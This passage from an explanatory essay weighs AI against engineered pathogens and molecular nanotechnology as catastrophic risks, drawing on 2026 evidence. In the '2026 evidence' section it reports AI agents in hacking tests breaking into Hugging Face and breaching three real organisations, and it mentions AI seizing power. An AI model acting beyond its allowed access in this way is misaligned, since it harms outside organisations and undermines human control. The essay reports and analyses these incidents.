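The best-known opposing view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They expect AI to have profound effects, but reject the idea that these will arrive suddenly or escape human control.

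Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a new capability changes society only after a long chain of events. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can move only so fast. Factory owners who installed electric motors, for example, gained little until they had reorganised their buildings and work around them. According to an article in Prospect, AI systems for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often fail in real hospital use, and self-driving cars have taken much longer than expected because the road presents so many unusual situations. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades to transform most fields.

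A follow-up from September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can give millions of people a new capability overnight, but few may use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, puts the figures at less than 1% of free users and less than 7% of paying users. This is good evidence that people change their habits slowly, but poor evidence about how well the same systems would work without ordinary users, for example inside an AI company's own laboratory.

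Their second argument separates capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. A system may be very good at a task but have no authority to act, no money and no legal standing. In passages that the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes from the essay, they argue that people and organisations will keep control, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They also argue that biology does not set a fixed limit on human ability, because better tools, including AI, make people more capable. They predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software.

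Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to change this, because an AI that redesigned itself would still face limits outside its own design, including regulation, slow institutions and the need to try things in the real world. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. They say that if it is wrong, it will probably be wrong as a whole rather than in some detail.

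*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Its reasoning is sound, since AI might spread slowly, as electricity did, and still do an engineer's job, which electricity never could. Slow adoption is also a weak answer to Kulveit and colleagues, because the loss of influence they describe happens through adoption.

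The main disagreement is about how competition affects human control. Narayanan and Kapoor point to malpractice liability, professional codes and regulation, which deter doctors from delegating carelessly to AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues expect careful organisations to lose out to careless ones, which will then press for weaker rules. Medicine supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but lightly regulated industries, and armed forces that fear falling behind a rival, look more like what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

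### The evidence in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for its later Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

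The rise is large even after the correction, but because of the ceiling, the newest results can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. A 50% success rate is also far too low for most work that has to be right. A paper whose authors include Kapoor and Narayanan proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind (reported by the Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

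Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures that AI companies have published about their own research. Anthropic staff estimated in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. When the company compared its models with people at making decisions in AI research, Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

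None of these figures measures scientific progress directly. Staff may overestimate how much a tool helps them, more lines of code don't necessarily mean better code, and OpenAI's figure shows what the company spends rather than what it gets in return. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported smaller gains, of between 1.4 and 2 times.

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold estimate to test whether the feedback loop already sustains itself. Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The calculation has three steps:

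1. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so a given percentage increase in research effort brings about the same percentage gain in efficiency.
2. Given how strongly the index responds to more efficient algorithms, progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.
3. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point.

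By this estimate, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. Reaching the threshold would have required productivity to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and speeding up people's tasks usually speeds up research as a whole by less. But 9% is an average over a period that began with almost no measurable benefit, so the latest models may contribute more per point. The estimates of algorithmic progress and research inputs are also rough and partly out of date. The result is good evidence that an explosion has not begun, but it is of little help in predicting whether one will begin in 2028.

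AI progress can also be fast without being self-sustaining. The test holds computing power and staff fixed, whereas companies keep buying chips and hiring people. Revenue from better models pays for more chips, which help to produce better models. That loop could break too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

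Outside the AI companies, the figures are much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish.

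Two incidents that came to light in July make it harder to accept Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard. METR's August investigation found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests. Neither incident came close to a loss of human control over society.

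### What would strengthen each view

The best evidence for an approaching explosion would be a controlled trial inside an AI company in which a one-point rise on the index increased research output by more than 15%. Faster progress while the supply of chips and researchers stayed flat would be nearly as good. A new record on a coding benchmark would be much weaker evidence, because it might reflect narrow ability or more computing power.

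The strongest support for the normal-technology view would be several more years in which capabilities rise steeply while productivity and employment barely change. Poor results from AI companies would not help it much. Narayanan and Kapoor say their case doesn't depend on capabilities stalling, and that a disappointing model release shouldn't persuade people of their view. It would count against them if AI clearly beat well-equipped teams of human forecasters, or if a heavily regulated field changed rapidly. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the EA Forum, appears to credit Narayanan with saying he would also significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26.

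Gradual disempowerment would show up in different statistics, possibly while economic growth looked healthy. Labour's share of national income would fall well below 60% and stay there, though this alone could just mean that human shareholders were getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

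Some of the most useful data is private. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures comparing what AI companies spend on running AI systems to do research with what they spend on staff and experiments. Without those figures, outsiders might not learn that the feedback loop had become self-sustaining until some time after it happened.

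## The case that engineered pathogens are as urgent as AI

Laboratories already hold dangerous pathogens, and scientists already know how to alter them, so biosecurity researchers can argue that the danger is urgent without predicting further breakthroughs. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND Corporation scientist calls pandemics and nuclear war real, tangible concerns, more so than "AI doom". 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* puts the subject among the most pressing problems to work on, though it notes that much about the risk is still unclear.

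Pathogens are unusual weapons because they copy themselves. In 1966 the US military accidentally dropped four hydrogen bombs in Spain, and one was missing for months, but it could not multiply while it was lost. The Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* (2025) points out that a self-reproducing weapon would not be confined to the place of release. If infections doubled every three days, one case would become about a thousand in a month. Defenders would have to stop every such release, because an attacker would need only one success.

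The tools are also getting cheaper and easier to obtain. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that much of the institute's work on biology concerned a "massive democratization" of the ability to create pathogens. Some doubt that wider access to tools lets more people do harm. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists the idea that amateur biology would equip terrorists as one of the field's "myths".

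### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few organisations with a lot. They model an attack as a chain of steps from intent to release, and an actor has to get through all of them. In simplified form, for a chain of *n* steps:

**expected releases = number of actors × share who try × (chance of success at each step)ⁿ**

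As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people have some relevant training and one in 10,000 of them tries to cause a pandemic. That makes ten attempts, each with an assumed 50% chance of success at every step. Suppose also that 20 governments or other large organisations could run a serious programme and one of them tries to use it, with a 95% chance of success at every step.

| Steps in the chain | Expected releases, weak actors | Expected releases, strong actors |
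|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.86 |

If an attack requires ten steps, the strong actors are about 60 times as dangerous as all the weak ones together, but with three steps the weak actors are more dangerous. In Sandberg and Nelson's fuller model, too, an attack is more likely to come from a powerful actor unless it requires only a few steps.

The formula includes the number of actors and their intent once each, but it includes their competence at every step. Doubling the number of would-be attackers doubles the risk, but raising the weak actors' chance of success at each step from 50% to 70% would increase their total in the ten-step chain 29-fold, to 0.28. This is why biosecurity researchers worry about anything that makes each stage slightly easier, including AI. However, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* finds that the most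 serious warnings about AI rest on limited evidence.

A single very hard step can reverse the result. Montague (2023) describes Sandberg and Nelson as attributing most of the danger to weak actors, which is true only for the short chains, but he also notes their caveat that one step might be much harder than the rest. Suppose weak actors had a 1% chance of completing one of the three steps in the shortest chain, and strong actors had a 50% chance. The totals would fall to about 0.03 for weak actors and 0.45 for strong ones, so strong actors would again have the higher total.

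Nobody has good figures for any of these inputs, so the model can't be used to estimate the probability of an attack. It is more useful as a warning against planning for only one kind of attacker. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of a US defence agency, who similarly complain that work on AI and biology concentrates on the lone terrorist and neglects states and organised groups.

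### Attacks, accidents and Covid-19

Past attacks suggest that a biological attack requires many steps rather than few. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with far more money than most terrorist groups, tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s and failed. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, but investigators concluded that the sender was a government researcher who had taken the anthrax from his own laboratory.

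Both cases appear in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022), which lists 71 incidents. Manheim and Lewis suggest that a large biodefence programme may create more terrorist risk than it removes, because it trains people to grow the organisms it is meant to defend against.

States have gone much further. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development of biological weapons since 1975, but the Soviet Union ran a secret programme anyway. In 1979 a plant at Sverdlovsk released anthrax after workers removed a filter and did not replace it. Manheim and Lewis count more than 100 deaths. The outbreak stayed local because anthrax rarely passes from person to person. The Soviet programme also worked on smallpox, which spreads between people. A weapons test in 1971 infected someone on a passing ship, and the authorities quarantined thousands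 of people and vaccinated more than 50,000 to stop the outbreak.

Most of the 71 incidents were laboratory accidents that infected one person or nobody, but a few spread further. In 2004 two researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work, and it spread to people outside the laboratory, killing the mother of one researcher. Only the influenza of 1977 spread on a large scale, infecting millions. People almost certainly reintroduced that virus, but nobody knows whether it came from a laboratory accident, a weapons programme or a vaccine trial.

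The list is a rough minimum. Manheim and Lewis did not search systematically, their table has errors (it lists smallpox as a bacterium), and laboratories have good reasons to keep quiet about mistakes. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of the 71. Reporting is compulsory in Canada, so its figures give some idea of what goes unrecorded elsewhere. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, count 361 confirmed exposures there between 2016 and 2022. Their figure includes much milder organisms, so it isn't directly comparable with the 71. Exposure also rarely leads to illness. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* reports 67 pathogens and toxins involved in that year's confirmed exposure incidents, but only three confirmed infections and no exposure to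 the most dangerous class of pathogen. Accidents are common and very few start outbreaks, but if the laboratory explanation for 1977 is right, one probably contributed to a pandemic.

Covid-19, whose origin is still disputed, tested how well the world could respond to a pandemic. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and by December regulators had authorised vaccines that had passed large trials. Those vaccines were developed far faster than any before them, but the virus had already spread worldwide. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) uses the pandemic as a stress test to diagnose failures in existing monitoring systems. If an engineered virus spread as fast and killed a much larger share of those it infected, eleven months would be too long to wait for a vaccine.

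### Could a pandemic kill everyone?

Those 15 million deaths were about 0.2% of the world's population. If 7,000 survivors were enough for humanity to recover, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of the 8 billion people now alive to cause extinction. The Black Death killed perhaps half the population in parts of Europe, and societies there carried on.

Sceptics add that the pathogen would have to be almost always fatal, spread before people noticed it, and work in every climate and on people of every genetic background. Changing one trait of an organism often weakens another, and no attacker could test the result on a realistic scale without being noticed. Very few groups want to kill everybody, including themselves. The philosopher David Thorstad, among others, argues that published estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics lack adequate support.

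Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the study of natural extinction rates described earlier and now works on biosecurity at the funder Coefficient Giving, replies to part of this in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*. Natural pathogens evolve to reproduce, not to kill as many people as possible, so the worst disease in history is a poor guide to the worst one somebody could design. He attributes more than 99% of the biological risk of extinction to technology. This answers the argument from the Black Death but doesn't show that a pathogen with all the required properties is possible.

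Snyder-Beattie has moved closer to the sceptics and now thinks that even exotic biological threats are unlikely to kill everyone directly. He also discounts some of the more dramatic scenarios. For example, if all photosynthesis stopped, the atmosphere would still hold more than 1,000 years' worth of oxygen. If every crop vanished, industry could make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions of people alive.

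He thinks most of the existential risk is indirect. A virus might kill so many people that the survivors could never rebuild industrial civilisation, or an AI system might use a pathogen while seizing power. There is little evidence about whether survivors could rebuild, because no society has lost nearly everyone and had no neighbours to help. The second risk belongs as much to AI as to biology, so a ranking shouldn't count it under both.

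Thorstad has a separate objection that applies to every extinction risk. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that people overvalue prevention when they ignore the risks that would remain. Suppose humanity faces a 10% chance of extinction in every century. It would then survive nine more centuries on average. Cutting the risk to 9% for this century alone raises that average to 9.1 centuries, a gain of ten years. The gain is vast only if later centuries become much safer.

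If preventing extinction is worth less than its advocates think, the case for biosecurity gets stronger, because preventing a pandemic that kills 100 million people counts for more by comparison. Hardly anybody disputes that such a pandemic is possible. Someone who cares only about extinction has good reason to rank engineered pathogens below AI, but the case for treating the two as equally urgent is much stronger for catastrophes that humanity would survive.

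### Mirror life

The most serious challenge to the sceptics comes from mirror bacteria, which nobody has built. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either, yet it could feed on simple nutrients that have no handedness. *The four pillars* (2025), an essay by Snyder-Beattie on biological defence, describes a worst case in which a single organism infects people, animals and plants, survives in soil or dust, and spreads worldwide within months. Everyone would be as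 vulnerable to it as a person with a severe immune deficiency is to ordinary infections.

This scenario weakens two of the sceptical arguments. Isolation protects people from each other but not from contaminated dust. Nobody would need to perfect the organism's lethality either, because the danger would come from its basic chemistry.

In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*. Adamala had earlier worked towards a mirror cell herself. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence shows the bacteria would be safe, and that funders not support the attempt. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and can't reproduce. They thought the ability to create mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away.

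The response in 2025 was quick by the standards of scientific governance. Scientists and policymakers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June to discuss the risks of mirror cells, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating them. Neither step is legally binding. But the field had an unusual opportunity to act before it had built a mirror cell, while few careers or companies depended on building one.

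Mirror life is also an exception to the claim that biological danger needs no further breakthrough. Known pathogens could cause a pandemic now, but mirror life, the biological threat with the strongest case for being existential, still depends on years of difficult research.

### Defences and their state in 2026

Some defences try to stop attackers from obtaining a pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can screen orders by checking the customer and whether the requested sequence belongs to something dangerous. In the risk-chain model, a check that cut the chance of success at one step to a tenth would cut the expected number of releases to a tenth, whatever the length of the chain. Screening works less well if an attacker can go to a supplier that doesn't screen, and the rules still differ from country to country. According to Big Think, Britain issued voluntary guidance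 in 2024 and has said it will make screening mandatory if necessary, while the European Union's proposed Biotech Act includes safeguards.

If prevention fails, *The four pillars* proposes using protective equipment, cleaner buildings, early detection and rapid development of drugs and vaccines. Snyder-Beattie argues against preparing a cure for each likely pathogen in advance, because a determined attacker could choose a different one. But every pathogen has to enter a body, and air is the hardest route to block.

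His preferred device is a reusable rubber respirator that filters out at least 99% of particles. If it filters air in both directions, and an infected person and a healthy one both wear it, at most one particle in 10,000 gets through (1/100 × 1/100). The respirator costs less than $50, lasts more than ten years in storage and needs no new filter for six months.

Snyder-Beattie cites estimates that the United States would need to protect 12 to 45 million workers to keep power, water and other essential services running. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. He also suggests that 30 million could cost less than $500 million, or under $17 each. He lists the usual price as $20 to $80, so the cheaper plan depends on manufacturers lowering the price.

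Filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill pathogens in indoor air. One type of lamp, far-UVC, might be safe to run while people are in the room. Snyder-Beattie also proposes emergency methods that households could use, but he calls these speculative and wants them tested before anyone relies on them. Clean rooms would matter most against mirror bacteria, since people can't wear respirators while they eat.

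Early detection matters because a disease could spread for a long time before anyone fell seriously ill. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so it can in principle reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. *The four pillars* sets a target of finding a new pathogen when 0.1% of people have caught it. If infections doubled every three days, the pathogen would reach almost everyone after ten more doublings, or about a month. The detection programmes that existed in 2025 were pilots.

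Snyder-Beattie, who funds this work, estimated in October 2025 that the first three defences might be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. But government funding may be falling. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity* reports that proposed US cuts would take about $5.4 billion, or half, from the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

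These plans also depend on human behaviour, which is harder to engineer. Snyder-Beattie reasonably assumes that people would wear their masks properly if infection meant certain death. But during Covid-19 many people refused to wear masks because they thought their own risk was small. A disease that killed one in twenty might therefore do more damage than the plans suggest, even though the same equipment could stop a far more lethal one.

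### Why biology looks more tractable

People who rank AI as the larger danger often still think that biosecurity spending buys more certain progress. A respirator that blocks particles will also block those carrying a virus nobody has anticipated, and engineers can measure how well it works. There is no comparable test of whether an AI more intelligent than its makers will keep acting as they intend. Cleaner air and faster vaccine development also save lives from influenza and other natural diseases, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

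Snyder-Beattie once thought that full protection against something like mirror bacteria would have to wait until advanced AI had made the world much richer. He now believes that existing filters and respirators could protect a household, and that the open question is whether they can protect enough households to keep a society working. If he is right, the main problem is manufacturing and storing the equipment, which governments know how to do.

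Preventing attacks is harder than surviving them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Sandberg says the Oxford institute explored tracing a pathogen back to the laboratory that altered it. This method might deter a government that fears retaliation, but it would do little to deter an attacker who expected to die in the outbreak.

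## The case for taking molecular nanotechnology seriously

Eric Drexler has argued since the 1980s that it is possible to build factories that could make almost anything, including more of themselves. Such a factory would be even harder to inspect than a vaccine laboratory. Nobody has built one, but respondents to a 2008 survey ranked nanotechnology weapons level with AI as a danger.

### What Drexler proposed

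Drexler begins his first book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), by observing that atoms make soil in one arrangement and ripe strawberries in another. All technology arranges atoms, and he thought our methods were still primitive. He imagined tiny "assemblers" that would put reactive molecules exactly where a designer wanted them. The journalist Rudy Baum wrote in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003) that Drexler's book described a future with production without pollution, the settlement of the solar system and something close to immortality. Near-immortality alone would meet Bostrom's definition of a posthuman condition.

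In *Nanosystems* (1992), a much more technical book, Drexler described a factory that might fit on a desk. Tiny conveyors would carry simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon and nitrogen. Positioning devices would press each molecule against a chosen spot on the workpiece, where it would bond. Larger devices would join the parts into bigger ones, following a data file as a 3D printer does. Chemists normally mix ingredients in a liquid and rely on random motion to bring the molecules together, which gives them far less control over where a reaction happens.

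The devices would make up for their small size by working fast. An arm a millionth as long has to move only a millionth as far, so at the same speed it makes a million times as many movements per second. Drexler calculated that such a system could assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (about 2 hours 47 minutes).

These factories have little to do with the nanotechnology already on sale. The US government uses the word for almost any work on matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), including research on materials such as carbon nanotubes. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), notes that the 2015 federal budget gave nanotechnology more than $1.5 billion but that nobody was making a focused effort to build Drexler's factories. Drexler complains in *AI has unblocked progress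 toward advanced nanotechnologies* that the term "got hijacked to fund research into nanomaterials". Nanoparticles may harm people's health, but Open Philanthropy knew of no argument that they could cause a global catastrophe.

### Factories that build factories

Suppose one kilogram of equipment can build another kilogram of the same equipment in a day. After ten days there is about a tonne, and after 20 days about 1,000 tonnes. After 30 days the total is

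**1 kg × 2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion kg**

or roughly a million tonnes. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology made the same point to Open Philanthropy (2014), with the condition that the factories would need enough feedstock. *Nanosystems* proposes production systems that double in less than 10,000 seconds, so 30 doublings would take about three and a half days. If each doubling took three days, the same growth would still take only 90 days.

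Limited supplies of material and energy would soon stop this growth. On the thirtieth day alone, the factories would need more than 500,000 tonnes of suitable feedstock. If making each kilogram took 10 kilowatt-hours, somewhat less than smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes, that day's production would use around 6% of the world's electricity. Four days later, production would need all of the world's electricity. The factories would also have to get rid of their waste heat, and faults could build up from one copy to the next.

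These limits cap the final total but do little to slow the early growth. An owner who ran out of feedstock after 20 days would still have 1,000 tonnes of equipment that could switch from copying itself to making something else. This is the strongest part of Drexler's argument, because it holds even if his speed estimates are much too optimistic. But it requires a factory that can make all its own parts.

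### Weapons, arms races and runaway machines

The most direct danger is that the factories would make weapons cheaply and in large numbers. Open Philanthropy was especially concerned about new types of drones, and about centrifuges for enriching uranium, which would become much easier to produce. A terrorist group with one factory could make more factories, so it might not need a large industrial base. Drexler suggests designing factories to make only a limited range of products. That could work for factories sold to the public, but a government that wanted weapons would build a factory without the restriction.

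Rapid doubling could also make an arms race very unstable. If two countries start with the same amount of equipment and double it daily, but one starts ten days earlier, that country will have 1,024 times as much as its rival until a shortage slows its growth. A country that expected to fall behind would have a reason to attack first. Phoenix thought one country might use force to stop another from getting the technology. Drexler's advice could make this worse, since he wrote in 2003 that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would be equivalent to "unilateral disarmament".

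Early accounts gave more attention to runaway replicators. Drexler wrote in 1986 that artificial "plants" no more efficient than solar cells could outcompete real ones. In the scenario known as grey goo, tiny machines turn living matter into copies of themselves until little else is left. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, calls this "global ecophagy", the eating of the world's ecosystems.

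Phoenix and Drexler tried to correct this picture in their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They argued that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines, as Drexler (2004) explains in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. A factory that depends on prepared feedstock stops when the supply runs out. To operate in the wild, a machine would have to find and digest its own raw materials, and nobody would give an ordinary factory those abilities by mistake. Drexler thought the scare had distracted people from strategic competition between countries.

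The concern therefore moved from accidents to deliberate use. Phoenix's Center for Responsible Nanotechnology states that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of accidental grey goo, but that the laws of physics don't appear to rule out building grey goo on purpose (reprinted in Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). "Absolutely" is too strong for a technology that doesn't exist, though the reasoning about accidents is sound. Phoenix thinks somebody will probably try to make such machines eventually. He and Drexler expect other dangers to matter sooner, and ordinary weapons seem more likely than grey goo because far more people have a use for them.

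Molecular nanotechnology could also have safety benefits. Snodin (2022) suggests in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* that states might replace nuclear and biological weapons with new ones that are more useful to them and less likely to end civilisation. He is very unsure whether the technology would be good or bad overall, so he would rather nobody sped it up.

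### The dispute over feasibility

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. Smalley argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, and that atoms would stick to them. In 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters between the two men.

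Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. Ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted the point about ribosomes but objected that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that biology can't make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would position molecules mechanically, keeping them away from anything they shouldn't react with. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will usually produce the wrong reaction. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

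Drexler won the argument about fingers, but Smalley's final objection is much stronger. Experiments would have to show how many reactions can be controlled this way, and neither man had enough experimental evidence to settle the question. Smalley was wrong to treat Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an admission that the idea couldn't work. Drexler wrote that his analysis had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny, but Open Philanthropy later found that few nanoscientists knew his work well, so the lack of a refutation in that time is weak evidence that he was right.

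*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for research into the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles. Open Philanthropy found only two pages in it on ideas like Drexler's. There the Royal Society said it had seen no peer-reviewed evidence that such machines were possible and no interest in them from mainstream science or industry, but it did not show that they were impossible. Its criticism also seemed to be aimed at the assemblers Drexler described in 1986 rather than the factories he described in 1992.

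The US National Research Council looked at the question more carefully, at the request of Congress. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), it accepted that people can make materials and moderately complex devices by letting molecules arrange themselves. But simple self-assembly cannot correct errors. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a product that takes a million steps has about a 37% chance of being perfect, and one that takes ten million steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. Manufacturers avoid this problem in practice by sorting and purifying parts at each stage, and Drexler's designs include spare components so that a few failures don't matter.

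The council identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that a computer model of a stable structure doesn't provide a way to build it. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory. It compared Drexler's work to a 1903 paper on space rockets and to current studies of space elevators. The comparison fairly describes how open the question was, because rockets later reached space but nobody has built a space elevator.

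### Why attention fell

By 2015 the dispute had changed little. Open Philanthropy interviewed five people with relevant knowledge, who generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle but disagreed about the details. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version powerful enough to be dangerous might be possible within a decade, given large investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. Neither the investment nor the agreement followed, so the passing of that decade doesn't refute Drexler and Phoenix's estimate.

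Drexler's older forecasts are harder to defend. A commenter on the EA Forum post *How and why to read Drexler on AI* reports that in 1995 Drexler expected complete assemblers, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026. A later evaluation apparently ranked him last of seven futurists. This record is a good reason to distrust his dates, but it has little bearing on the chemistry.

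Snodin, who has a doctorate in DNA nanotechnology, made the most detailed public estimates. They cover both Drexler's kind of factory and any "advanced nanotechnology" that could manufacture equally well, whatever its method. He also considered separately the cases where transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives first.

| Question | Snodin's estimate in 2022 |
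|---|---|
| Is a complex, fast factory of Drexler's type possible in principle? | about 50% |
| Could it also make a wide range of products cheaply? | 5–25% |
| Is advanced nanotechnology of any kind possible in principle? | 20–70% |
| Will it arrive by 2040, before transformative AI? | 1–2% |
| Will it arrive by 2040 at all? | 4–5% |

He calls these guesses unstable, and they are consistent with very different conclusions. He also guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace the remaining 90% would take another 315 years, but his median date is around 2110 if the technology is possible, so he must expect progress to speed up.

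Low odds in the near term only partly explain the neglect. Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought a sudden leap would be extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a government ran a secret programme. Waiting is therefore reasonable, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* likewise says that low investment makes the issue less urgent. Snodin, who has since changed his name to Benedict Bruckamp and now works on evaluating AI models, put relevant funding at $10–100 million a year. He estimated that over the previous five years his part of the effective altruism movement had never had more than the equivalent of half a full-time person on nanotechnology strategy, and he wanted two or three people to spend at least half their time on it.

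### The technology in 2026

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) found the field still at an early stage and scattered across specialities. The most visible progress has been in protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. David Baker's laboratory starts with a shape nobody has found in nature and designs a sequence that will fold into it. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers.

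This matters for what Drexler calls the soft path. He would use proteins and other biological molecules in water to build a simple printer with a resolution of about a nanometre. The printer's head would uncover chosen sites on a surface so that molecules in the liquid could attach there. Such machines would then help to build stiffer ones, and eventually the dry factories of *Nanosystems*. AI makes the first parts much easier to design, but the later steps remain. The physicist Richard Jones, who also prefers to start with soft materials, doubts that anyone knows how to get from soft machines to hard ones. When Snodin wrote, nobody had even shown that a protein structure could position molecules for assembly.

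DNA can serve as a building material too. In DNA origami, strands fold into planned three-dimensional shapes because their bases pair in predictable ways. Researchers can use these shapes as scaffolding to hold other molecules in place. But the method is a form of self-assembly, so errors in large structures remain a problem.

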